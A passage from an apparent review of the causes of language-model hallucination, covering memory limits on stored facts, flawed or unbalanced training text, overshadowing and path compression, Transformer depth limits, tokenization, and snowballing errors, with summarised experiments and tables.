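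However, the high confidence depends on the training mix. If training gave falsehoods a thousand times the total weight of facts, the best score for the accepted claims would be only 1/11. The model still couldn't distinguish the facts from the accepted falsehoods, but it would not be confident about either.

Guo and Li tested the theory by training two-layer Transformers with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters to tell 15,145 random 15-letter strings, which served as the facts, from other random strings. As predicted, some of the other strings scored as high as the facts. Judging by their scores, the models used close to 2 bits of memory per parameter, about 12 percent more than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Giving facts more weight in training improved recall but sharply increased the number of other strings that scored high. When facts had little weight, the scores of both groups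 spread out instead of gathering at one value, which the theory does not predict.

A test on real data used ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books. A small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, learned to tell 10,000 ISBNs from false ones with a real prefix and a valid check digit, while the weights of the pretrained model Qwen3.5-2B stayed frozen. Over twelve runs, some with ISBNs and some with random digits, memory use was 14 to 22 percent above the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster, but storing ISBNs took no less memory than storing random digits. Kalai and Vempala had suggested limited capacity as a cause of invented book references, and this result makes that more plausible for the arbitrary parts of a reference.

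These models were trained on claims labeled true or false, but pretraining text is mostly unlabeled, so the exact pattern of scores may not carry over to a base model. The memory bound is more general, because it covers any method that ends by accepting or rejecting claims, however it scores them.

### Facts stored too roughly to recall

A model that has to answer a question, and cannot just accept or reject a claim, may also get wrong a fact that it saw in training. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate this error from guessing about unseen facts. Suppose there are N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers. A model sees the answers to M of the questions and has B bits in which to store them. Its error rate on a random question is then at least

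(M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K)

Here δ(r) is the lowest error rate possible with r bits per answer. The first term covers questions from the training data, and the second covers guesses on all the others. The first term is zero if the model has at least log₂ K bits per answer.

With ten possible answers, exact storage takes 3.32 bits per question, so 160 bits can hold 48 answers. A model that spreads 160 bits across 500 answers has 0.32 bits for each and will get at least 65 percent of the questions wrong, even though it was trained on every answer. Storing 48 answers exactly and guessing the other 452 would be worse, with about 81 percent wrong. As with Guo and Li's filter, storing everything imperfectly gives the lowest average loss.

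Wang and colleagues tested this by teaching Qwen3-8B invented facts that linked random names to digits from 0 to 9. They used LoRA adapters of three sizes, set by a number called the rank. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers to questions about these facts. Random guessing would get 90 percent wrong.

| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
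| 4 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 70.4 | 88.4 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 38.2 | 86.2 |
| 64 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 71.2 |

The errors increase with the number of facts and decrease with adapter size, as the theory predicts. But the model saw each fact only about 20 times, and repetition affects how much a network stores, so some errors may come from too little training rather than too little memory. In another test, rewording the questions made errors more common, which suggests trouble with recall as well as storage.

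### Competition between rules and facts

Real knowledge also includes patterns, which save memory because one stored fact can answer many questions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, when each underlying fact determined the answers to ten questions, the error rate on 28,672 questions fell from 87 to 56 percent. But storing the patterns also takes memory. Guo and Li argue that models learn grammar and other common structure first, because these reduce the loss the most, and that arbitrary facts get only the capacity that remains.

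*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) expresses this competition as a lower bound on the share of false claims a model accepts. If the model accepts every true fact and has R bits per fact, that share is at least 2⁻ᴿ, again assuming that facts are a tiny fraction of all claims. For example, a model with 1,000 bits for 100 arbitrary facts has 10 bits per fact, so the minimum is about 0.1 percent. If 400 of those bits go to general rules, each fact has 6 bits and the minimum rises to about 1.6 percent.

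They also trained small Transformers on facts that combine by rules, much as "Alice's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Carol" imply that Carol is Alice's grandmother. For each model, they set a cutoff low enough to accept every true fact and counted the false claims that also passed. With 24,704 basic facts, models learning 6,400 rules generally accepted more falsehoods than models of the same size learning 16 or 256 rules. Larger models accepted fewer, and with enough parameters they accepted none. These experiments support the predicted direction of the effect but not its size, because they did not measure how much memory went to rules and how much to facts.

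### Whether larger models escape the limit

The zero in this experiment is consistent with the theorems because they allow the number of plausible false claims to grow without limit, whereas a large enough memory can hold an exact list of the facts when that number is finite. In the example with a million facts and a billion false claims, the list takes about 11.4 bits per fact, less than twice what the 1 percent filter takes. With a million times as many false claims, the list would take about 31 bits per fact. The filter would still take only 6.6, but it would accept a million times as many falsehoods.

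How much memory real knowledge requires is uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. That is far more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks, though the two estimates cover different collections and assume different amounts of repetition.

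Making a model larger also does not fully make up for the rarity of a fact. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that factual recall improves with model size and with how often a topic comes up. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025) with 400,000 invented profiles. For people who appeared only four times, a model with 7.2 million parameters got nearly everything wrong, and one with about 253 million got about 40 percent right. When these models failed, they wrote fluent false profiles.

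More memory does not help with facts that the training text leaves out, because a larger B reduces only the first term of Wang and colleagues' bound. A search tool can supply some of these facts. To abstain on the rest, the model has to tell an unfamiliar name from one it has stored.

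## Errors and imbalances in the training text

The memory experiments used training text in which every stated fact was true, and in most of them every fact appeared equally often. Web text contains mistakes, outdated claims, and details that its sources don't support, and it mentions some facts millions of times and others once. All of these can lead a model to produce falsehoods, and uneven frequencies can do so even when every sentence is true.

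### False and contradictory statements

The training loss rewards matching the frequencies in the text, so a model can give outdated claims a higher probability than current ones. If two-thirds of the pages that name a company's chief executive were written before the job changed hands, the best prediction for an undated page gives the former chief executive a probability of two-thirds. Popular myths gain probability in the same way, and models often repeat them on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

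Still, models trained on contradictory text often favor the correct version. To find out when this happens, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small Transformers on 5,000 math problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. In one version of the text, the errors were random. In another, the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type followed the same false rule. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50 percent.

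The largest of these models, at 86 million parameters, scored 59 percent with random errors, while no model scored above 49 percent with a consistent false rule. Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, scored about 55 to 57 percent with random errors and about 50 percent with the consistent rule. With one false rule of a different design, some probability shifted from the false answers to the correct ones, so consistency may not be the only factor. When the consistent rule supplied 80 percent of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 90 percent of comparisons.

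Random errors also do less harm than consistent ones because they are spread across many wrong answers. If the right answer has half the probability and ten wrong answers share the rest equally, each wrong answer has 5 percent. Greedy decoding then gives the right answer every time, though sampling would still be wrong half the time. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models solved 53 percent of test problems after training on random errors and 36 percent after training on a consistent false rule.

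Krestnikov found the same weakness with ordinary prose. A program changed the names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on the mixture showed no preference for the original paragraphs.

### Replies that go beyond their source

Some training text comes in pairs, such as an article and its summary, or a passage and a reply based on it. If the second text contains details missing from the first, the loss rewards the model for giving probability to unsupported details. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls this mismatch "source-reference divergence" and lists it among the causes of hallucination.

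Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, looked for unsupported statements in three datasets of human conversations. In one of them, Wizard of Wikipedia, a speaker receives a short passage and uses it to reply. Two linguists checked 200 replies and found that 62 percent contained something the passage did not support. Much of this was harmless, because the linguists counted opinions, personal experiences and true facts from elsewhere as unsupported. But if a model learns to write "I went there last summer" from such replies, its statement is false because the model hasn't been anywhere.

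The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each dataset. DoHA has a separate attention mechanism for the passage, and CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with added tokens that steer it toward supported statements. The table gives the percentage of replies with unsupported content.

| Writer of the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
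| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Only CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia hallucinated less often than the human writers, and 42 percent of its replies there were faithful to the passage but did not fit the conversation. Many of these copied the passage. In the other cases, the models hallucinated more often than the human writers. Matching the frequencies in the data would not produce this increase. Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes, including the sampling method, but did not test them. The models are old and the mismatch was in fine-tuning data, but fine-tuning used the same objective as pretraining.

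### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a fact's frequency in the training text affects a model's accuracy in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25 percent on questions with about ten such documents to above 55 percent on those with about 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

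People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

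Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, repeated the comparison with better counts. They labeled the people, places and things in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and trained models with up to a billion parameters on the text. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views or the number mentioning either one. Larger models did better on facts found in at least 100 passages but hardly better on rarer ones. Even the largest model forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times. Using the names of the subject and answer, instead of "he" or "the 47th president", seemed to help with common facts.

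Other experiments suggest that size does help with rare material if the range of sizes is wide enough. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted artificial tasks into a web corpus at controlled frequencies and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. However, the tasks were comparison and modular addition, so a model could learn a rule from some examples and apply it to others, which it cannot do with people's birthplaces.

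Models sometimes get rare facts wrong even though they have stored them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of a set of Wikipedia pages. Strong recent models such as Gemini 3 Pro had stored the rare facts almost as often as the popular ones, but had much more trouble recalling the rare ones.

### Memory in place of the premise

A familiar statement can also cause an error even when the prompt contains everything the model needs. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. The researchers then replaced the premise with a random one about the same names, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". The conclusion is just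 as familiar but no longer follows, so a model that says it does is probably relying on memory.

McKenna and colleagues also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. With random premises, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to accept a conclusion they had called true. The researchers call this attestation bias. LLaMA and PaLM were base models, so post-training cannot be the source of their bias. About a tenth of the random premises did imply the conclusion by chance, which adds some noise to these figures.

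Names seem to trigger recall of the training text. With the original names, GPT-3.5 identified 92 percent of the valid inferences. This fell to 67 percent with rare names of the same type and 55 percent with common ones, although the logic was unchanged. McKenna and colleagues concluded that the more often something appears in a model's training text, the worse the model draws new inferences about it.

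A recent test does not clearly support that conclusion. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured the loss of accuracy in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model that generates reasoning before it answers. The average frequency of a document's real names in the training data did not clearly predict the loss (the correlation was −0.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero). Averaging over a whole document may hide an effect, or the effect may be weaker in newer models.

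When memory doesn't help, models also rely on how common the words are. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" implies "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the reverse. Specific phrases tend to be rarer than general ones, so a model can often get the direction right by accepting inferences from the rarer phrase to the more common one. To isolate this effect, McKenna and colleagues used random premises and replaced names with labels such as "location X". The three models were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference when the premise was rarer than the conclusion.

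These habits can make a model look better at reasoning than it is. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 on problems where relying on attestation gives the right answer and 11 on problems where it gives the wrong one.

### Common answers that hide rare ones

In knowledge overshadowing, a common fact replaces a rarer one that shares much of its wording. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Beijing as China's most important economic center, after learning "Beijing" as the answer to similar questions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematically how such associations can outweigh a constraint in the prompt.

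Huang and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on sequences of random tokens to watch overshadowing develop. The sequences in each group shared four background tokens, and one other token distinguished them. In the least unbalanced groups, five sequences had the same answer and the sixth had a different one. Early in training, the models often gave the common answer to the sixth sequence almost every time, but this error disappeared with enough training.

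Simple arithmetic shows why this can happen. At first, all six sequences have about the same loss, so the rare one contributes a sixth of the total. The model can improve quickly by ignoring the distinguishing token and giving the common answer a probability of 5/6 and the rare answer 1/6. Greedy decoding then always produces the common answer. But the rare sequence now accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining loss, so further training mostly corrects that error. In the experiments, the rare sequences' share of the loss also rose before the models recovered.

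Larger models began making the error sooner and recovered sooner, while larger datasets slowed recovery. Huang and colleagues infer that overshadowing persists in large pretrained models because training ends before the models have fully learned the rarer facts. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on a web-scale corpus.

PhantomCircuit is a method for finding the components responsible for overshadowing, in which a common answer displaces a rare one. It scores the connections inside a model by their effect on the choice between the two answers, and keeps the strongest as a "circuit". As overshadowing declined, attention heads that focused on the distinguishing token appeared in the circuit, and as it increased, some of these heads dropped out. In one model, such a head in layer 5 fed the next feed-forward layer, where the rare answer overtook the common one. Removing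 the top tenth of these heads from the circuits of two fine-tuned models was often enough to prevent the rare answer. The heads are therefore a likely cause of correct recall, at least for short artificial prompts.

### Shortcuts in stories about known graphs

In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied longer chains of facts. They trained Transformers from scratch on paths through graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by one-way links. They built the graphs themselves, so they knew every true link.

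In one experiment, the prompt listed some of the links in a ten-node graph and asked for a path that used only those. Early in training, the models often gave paths that were valid in the full graph but used links missing from the prompt. Dai and colleagues call this path reuse. It is more a goal-control failure than a factual error, because the links are real but the path breaks the prompt's constraint. Models trained on a fifth of the roughly four million available examples later learned to follow the prompt. Path reuse persisted in models trained on only 0.1 percent of the available examples, even though the loss kept falling.

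In another experiment, the prompt contained no links, so the model had to recall a path between two nodes from its weights. On graphs with 1,000 nodes, accuracy rose and then fell as training continued. In a graph divided into 100 loosely connected communities, it fell from 97 percent after 7 passes through the data to 83 percent after 49, but in a graph with ten dense communities, it stayed above 99 percent. The wrong paths tended to show path compression, skipping nodes with few outgoing links, so that "David → John → Kim" became "David → Kim".

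Dai and colleagues explain it by supposing that the model mixes direct links with pairs of nodes that often occur near each other. Suppose Ana has links to four people but not to Ben, and each of the four has two links, one of which goes to Ben. If the model gives direct links a weight of 0.6 and two-step links a weight of 0.4, each of Ana's four contacts gets 0.6/4, or 0.15. Half of all two-step walks from Ana end at Ben, so he gets 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, and becomes the most probable next name. The researchers assumed this mixture and did not measure it inside a model.

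To test for the effect in language, Dai and colleagues built a graph of 500 people in 25 communities, joined by 40 kinds of relationship, such as friend or supervisor. Gemini turned paths through the graph into stories of about 80 words. In one, Kimberly King works with Marlene Beck, who is friends with Scott Cox, whose supervisor is Gary Murphy. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers on these stories, then gave each model a name and had it write a story. They compared the length of the path in the story with that of the true path.

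In models of every depth, the stories preserved the most steps early in training, when the loss was already fairly low. The ratio then fell and settled at a lower level. A small model trained on real documents also compressed paths more late in training. However, the measure does not distinguish between inventing a relationship, which is a hallucination, and leaving someone out, which is not.

The researchers tried to repair path compression by fine-tuning models trained on bare graph paths, but did not test this on models trained on the stories. They started from copies saved after one, three and six passes through the training data, which had accuracies of 85, 75 and 68 percent respectively. Supervised fine-tuning on correct paths raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points, but it was unstable and sometimes made the most heavily trained copy worse. PPO, a reinforcement learning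 method, was more reliable and raised accuracy by up to about 30 points. However, PPO rewarded the model for using real links, which required a complete list of those links, and no such list exists for the facts in a web corpus.

### What cleaner data can fix

Correcting false statements should help most when many documents repeat the same error, since training already filters out some random errors. But repeated errors are also the hardest to find by comparing documents, because the documents agree. Krestnikov warns that coordinated errors could evade filters that rely on diversity. Unsupported details in paired texts are easier to find, because an editor can check each reply against its source.

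Models must be trained on more mentions of rare facts, but collecting more text adds few of them. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that even five times as much data would usually bring only small gains. Different corpora also tend to cover the same facts well. Across five corpora, document counts for the same questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

Removing some of the training text can help a small model memorize more facts. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that when the training data holds more facts than a model can store, the model stores fewer than it could, especially if some facts appear more often than others. When the researchers used the training loss to choose which text to keep, GPT-2 Small memorized 1.3 times as many facts. The drawback is that the model never sees some of the facts in the discarded text.

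Cleaning the training text does not stop a model from guessing at missing facts, because a calibrated model guesses even after training on error-free text. It would not prevent overshadowing or path compression either, because both appeared in data with no false statements. Changing how often the model sees each fact might prevent them, but the right amount of repetition is unclear. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored more with more repetition, while some of Dai and colleagues' models were already inventing more links after 49 passes than after seven.

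## Limits of the Transformer and of writing one token at a time

Even perfect training text would not help a model with a question that takes more steps to work out than the model can perform before its next token. The bounds that Kalai and colleagues proved apply to models of any design, but they do not account for how much computation a prediction takes. Some next-token probabilities are much harder to compute than others. If a document begins with "The answer is" and gives the derivation afterwards, a good predictor has to do the whole derivation before it writes the first digit.

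### A fixed number of steps for each token

In a Transformer, information moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones. It can return from a late layer to an early one only as a token that the model generates and then takes as input. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of operations a network can perform between one readable token and the next. Each operation has at most two inputs, and operations that don't depend on each other run in parallel. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third.

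For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the calculated upper limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps on a text of T tokens, or 11,662 steps at the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. In a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next, the chain of steps can grow in proportion to the length of the text. These figures are upper limits on what a network could compute, and a trained model may use far fewer steps.

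If widely believed conjectures hold, no circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can solve a standard planning problem, in which each action affects the choices available later. From this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. This could contribute to goal-control failures as well as factual errors. For example, the first sentence of a story has to suit an ending that the model has not yet written.

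### Using one fact to look up another

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies a task with just two steps. The prompt lists everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen") and everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), then asks for the profession of John's mother.

In the first attention layer, the query at the word "John" can find the sentence about John's mother and retrieve "Helen". To find Helen's profession, the model needs a query that contains "Helen", which it can't form until the next layer. A model with only one layer would have to retrieve everyone's profession at once.

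Peng and colleagues proved that this is impossible when the list is long enough. An arbitrary list that gives each of n people one of n professions contains n log₂ n bits of information. A layer has H attention heads, and each head outputs d numbers with p bits of precision. Everything a head takes from the list passes through d sums and one total that scales them, so the layer can take in at most H(d + 1)p bits. If this is R bits less than n log₂ n, the layer answers at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of random questions incorrectly.

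For example, a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can bring in 198,144 bits. That is too few for a list of more than about 14,350 people. On a list of 30,000 people, the layer would get at least 18.5 percent of the questions wrong.

The theorem covers a single attention layer, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't hold for multiple layers, so it can't explain why a model with dozens of layers gets such a question wrong. They also give a result for any fixed number of layers, on tasks such as deciding whether a chain of links connects two points. This result depends on an unproven conjecture about computer memory and applies only to problems above some unknown size.

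Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit for deeper models in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, without relying on any conjecture. In their task, the model applies L functions in sequence, each to the result of the one before. A small Transformer with L + 1 layers can do this, but one with L layers fails if H·d·p is at most n to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where n is now the length of the prompt. The theorem shows that depth matters in principle, but for two layers of the size in the example above, it applies only to prompts of more than 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens, far longer than a person could write.

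### Whether training makes use of the layers

A model may have enough layers for two look-ups without learning to perform them. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* trained Transformers with up to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers on a trillion tokens or more. The test prompt listed three people's birth years, then listed other people as born in the same year as one of the three. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model had to complete a sentence about Bob's birth year with 1987. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The largest Transformers reached about 50 percent when the prompt contained no other text, but they lost most of this advantage when 500 unrelated tokens were added.

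The training objective may be part of the problem. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested models on two-step questions whose intermediate answer appeared in no two-step training example. A standard Transformer and a looped Transformer, which runs the same layers more than once for each token, both answered almost none of them correctly. They then designed looped models that pass the intermediate answer to the second loop as a token. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained to predict only the final answer. When the models were trained to predict every token, as in pretraining, accuracy rose and then fell, even though they could still recall both facts.

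How a model learned facts also affects whether it can combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

Recent models can link more facts without thinking. In September 2026, Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on questions they had to answer immediately. One group of questions started from a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The models had to count the letters in that person's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers as the description of the city becomes less direct.

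| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani asked each question only 20 or 50 times, but Astra's accuracy fell with each additional step. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use. Subramani suggests that looping helps because the model gets another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers.

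*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also found a large improvement on some tasks but not on others. Without a chain of thought, Astra scored 100 percent on chains of up to ten look-ups, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63 percent. But it scored 31 percent on sudoku and 15 percent on KenKen, a similar number puzzle. People usually solve such puzzles by trying a number, following its consequences and going back if it fails, which takes many steps that depend on earlier ones.

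### Thinking as additional computation

Thinking lets a model do these steps one at a time. Peng and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing the facts that Alan Turing was born in London and that London is in the UK. Asked for Turing's country of birth, the model can first write "Turing was born in London". The word "London" then enters the network at the first layer, so the next pass can use it to look up the country. Chen and colleagues show that with L such steps, a one-layer Transformer can complete the chain of L functions that an L-layer model cannot complete without thinking.

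Every token of thinking takes another pass through the whole network, so 1,500 tokens of thinking take 1,500 passes before the answer begins. Each token also carries little information, at most about 18 bits even with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers at each position. Long chains of look-ups can therefore take many tokens. Peng and colleagues proved that, for a single layer, the number of thinking steps must grow at least in proportion to the square root of n/(Hdp).

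Stronger models need less thinking for the same problem. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5 without thinking solved 50 percent of tasks that take people about three minutes. This corresponds to about 1,500 tokens of thinking by the older model o3-mini. For GPT-6 Astra without thinking, the estimate is roughly 15 to 40 minutes, but it is uncertain because the tests contained too few long tasks.

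Additional tokens can help a model even when they don't lengthen its chain of steps. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77 percent to about 89 percent when researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt. The numbers contain no information about the problem, and because they are part of the prompt, the model doesn't feed any results back to its first layer while processing them. They probably help by giving the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. A wrong answer without thinking therefore doesn't prove that the problem needed more sequential steps.

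### Counting letters

When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered incorrectly. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made similar mistakes, with answers as high as 7. Counting the letters in a short word takes little computation, but the model receives tokens instead of letters, as it does with "strawberry". Suppose the software splits DEEPSEEK into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The model gets four ID numbers, and it can't tell from the number for EEP that the token contains two Es and a P. To count correctly, the model must have learned the spelling of each token from its training text.

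A model that writes out its reasoning can list D, E, E, P, S, E, E, K as separate tokens and then count them, but it must have learned how the original tokens are spelled. Any network that receives the same four token IDs lacks the spelling in its input, whether or not it uses attention. A Transformer that received one letter at a time would get the spelling directly. The difficulty therefore comes from how the text is encoded, which developers can change without changing the network.

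Current models can learn enough spelling to count the letters in some words without thinking. The Belgrade question in Subramani's test requires the number of letters in a surname that does not appear in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra answered it correctly in all 20 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 30 percent of its attempts, although its errors may have come from another step in the question.

### Continuing from its own mistakes

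During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the preceding text in a training document. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Kalai and colleagues list it among the proposed causes of hallucination, citing a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues. A model that matched human text perfectly would not have this problem, but an imperfect model can make a small error that leads to a passage unlike anything in its training data, where its predictions may be poor.

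A mistake can also lead to more mistakes when the model is predicting well. If a biography wrongly places someone at Harvard, a good predictor should treat a life in Massachusetts as more likely in the next sentence, because writers usually stay consistent with what they have already written. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes this effect as false text in the context strengthening the association with further false text.

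Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether models make false claims to justify an earlier error. They wrote three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer, followed by an explanation with at least one false claim. When they asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67 percent of its false claims as wrong and GPT-4 recognized 87 percent, so missing knowledge can't explain most of them.

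A model that gives its answer before its explanation can make errors it would otherwise recognize. Suppose a user asks whether 7,919 is prime and the model begins with "No". Checking the number takes many divisions, which the model may not be able to do before its first word. After "No", the model is likely to continue with a pair of factors. But 7,919 is prime, so any pair will be wrong, even if the model could have spotted the false multiplication when asked about it separately. Thinking before answering lets the model try the divisions first.

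In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for snowballing in newer models by checking the individual claims in long answers. Qwen3-8B's claims were unsupported 29 percent of the time after a supported claim and about 50 percent of the time after an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.71. The ratio was only 1.08 for the smallest model, which made unsupported claims 74 percent of the time even after a supported one. Chakrabarti used only answers containing both kinds of claim, to reduce the effect of difficult topics. Even so, two neighboring claims may both be wrong because they concern the same obscure detail.

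An intervention provides better evidence that one error causes the next. As each model wrote, Chakrabarti compared its probabilities with a stronger model's and lowered the probability of tokens on which the two differed unusually. Doing this only between one false claim and the next prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second false claims. Some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model's knowledge, because the method used its probabilities to choose which tokens to suppress.

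Snowballed errors are also harder to detect. A common way to measure a model's uncertainty is to generate several answers and check how much their meanings differ. In the Qwen3 models, uncertainty measured this way was 28 to 34 percent lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a series. A program that abstained only when this measure was high would miss many of the later errors.

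On one test, the share of false claims in Qwen3-32B's answers rose from 11 percent at the start to about 28 percent at the end, while for Qwen3-0.6B it rose from 63 to about 72 percent. The larger model had a much steeper relative increase but was more accurate throughout, so the data do not support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. Some of the increase may occur because answers begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones.

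### Whether errors must accumulate

A simple calculation seems to show that long outputs are almost certain to fail. If each token has an independent probability e of being a mistake, the probability that n tokens contain no mistakes is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01, this is about 37 percent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 percent for 1,000 tokens.

The result is alarming only if a single mistake ruins the whole output. A model can't delete a token it has generated, but it can write that the last step was wrong and try again. Suppose each token still has a 1 percent chance of introducing an error into correct reasoning, but the model also has some chance of correcting the error. The table gives the probability that the reasoning is correct at the end.

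| Chance of correction at each token | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

If a model has any chance of correcting its errors, its accuracy levels off instead of falling to zero. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that correction is often possible, since the models recognized most of their mistakes when asked separately. But the models hadn't corrected those mistakes in their original answers, so recognizing errors doesn't guarantee a high correction rate.

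Assistants routinely solve problems after more than a thousand tokens of thinking. If each token had a 1 percent chance of being wrong and models never corrected their mistakes, they would write 1,500 tokens without an error less than once in a million attempts. So either fatal mistakes are much rarer than one token in a hundred or models correct many of them, and success on long problems does not by itself show which explanation is right.

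Assuming independence can also make the calculation too pessimistic. Suppose 1 percent of claims are false on average, but false claims come in runs of ten. A run then begins at about one claim in a thousand, so about 90 percent of answers with 100 claims contain no errors. If the false claims were independent, only 37 percent would be free of errors. Snowballing concentrates the same number of errors in fewer answers.

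### Which errors a different architecture would avoid

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, argue that hallucination originates in the Transformer itself. In one example, when asked whether a bass seen at a concert is a fish, OLMo 2 answers yes. They attribute such errors to a conflict between a pathway that follows common word associations and another that uses the context. To test this, they measured what share of the total strength of a model's active connections supported the correct meaning in context. Hallucination rates tended to be lower when this share was higher (correlation −0.863).

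This is weak evidence that the architecture causes these errors. The measure comes from the final layer, where the connections directly shape the output, so a low score may be little more than another sign that the model is about to answer wrongly. A strong association between "bass" and "fish" could also come from their frequency in the training text. To show that the Transformer is the cause, researchers would have to train another kind of network on the same text and find that it makes fewer of these errors.

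*Physics of Language Models* makes such a comparison for tasks that use facts in the prompt, with three kinds of linear recurrent model trained on the same web corpus as the Transformers. None of them reliably beat guessing on the question about Bob's birth year either, so replacing attention with recurrence did not solve the two-step problem. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the theory beyond attention too, proving a version of Peng and colleagues' theorem for a single layer of a state-space model, a type of recurrent network.

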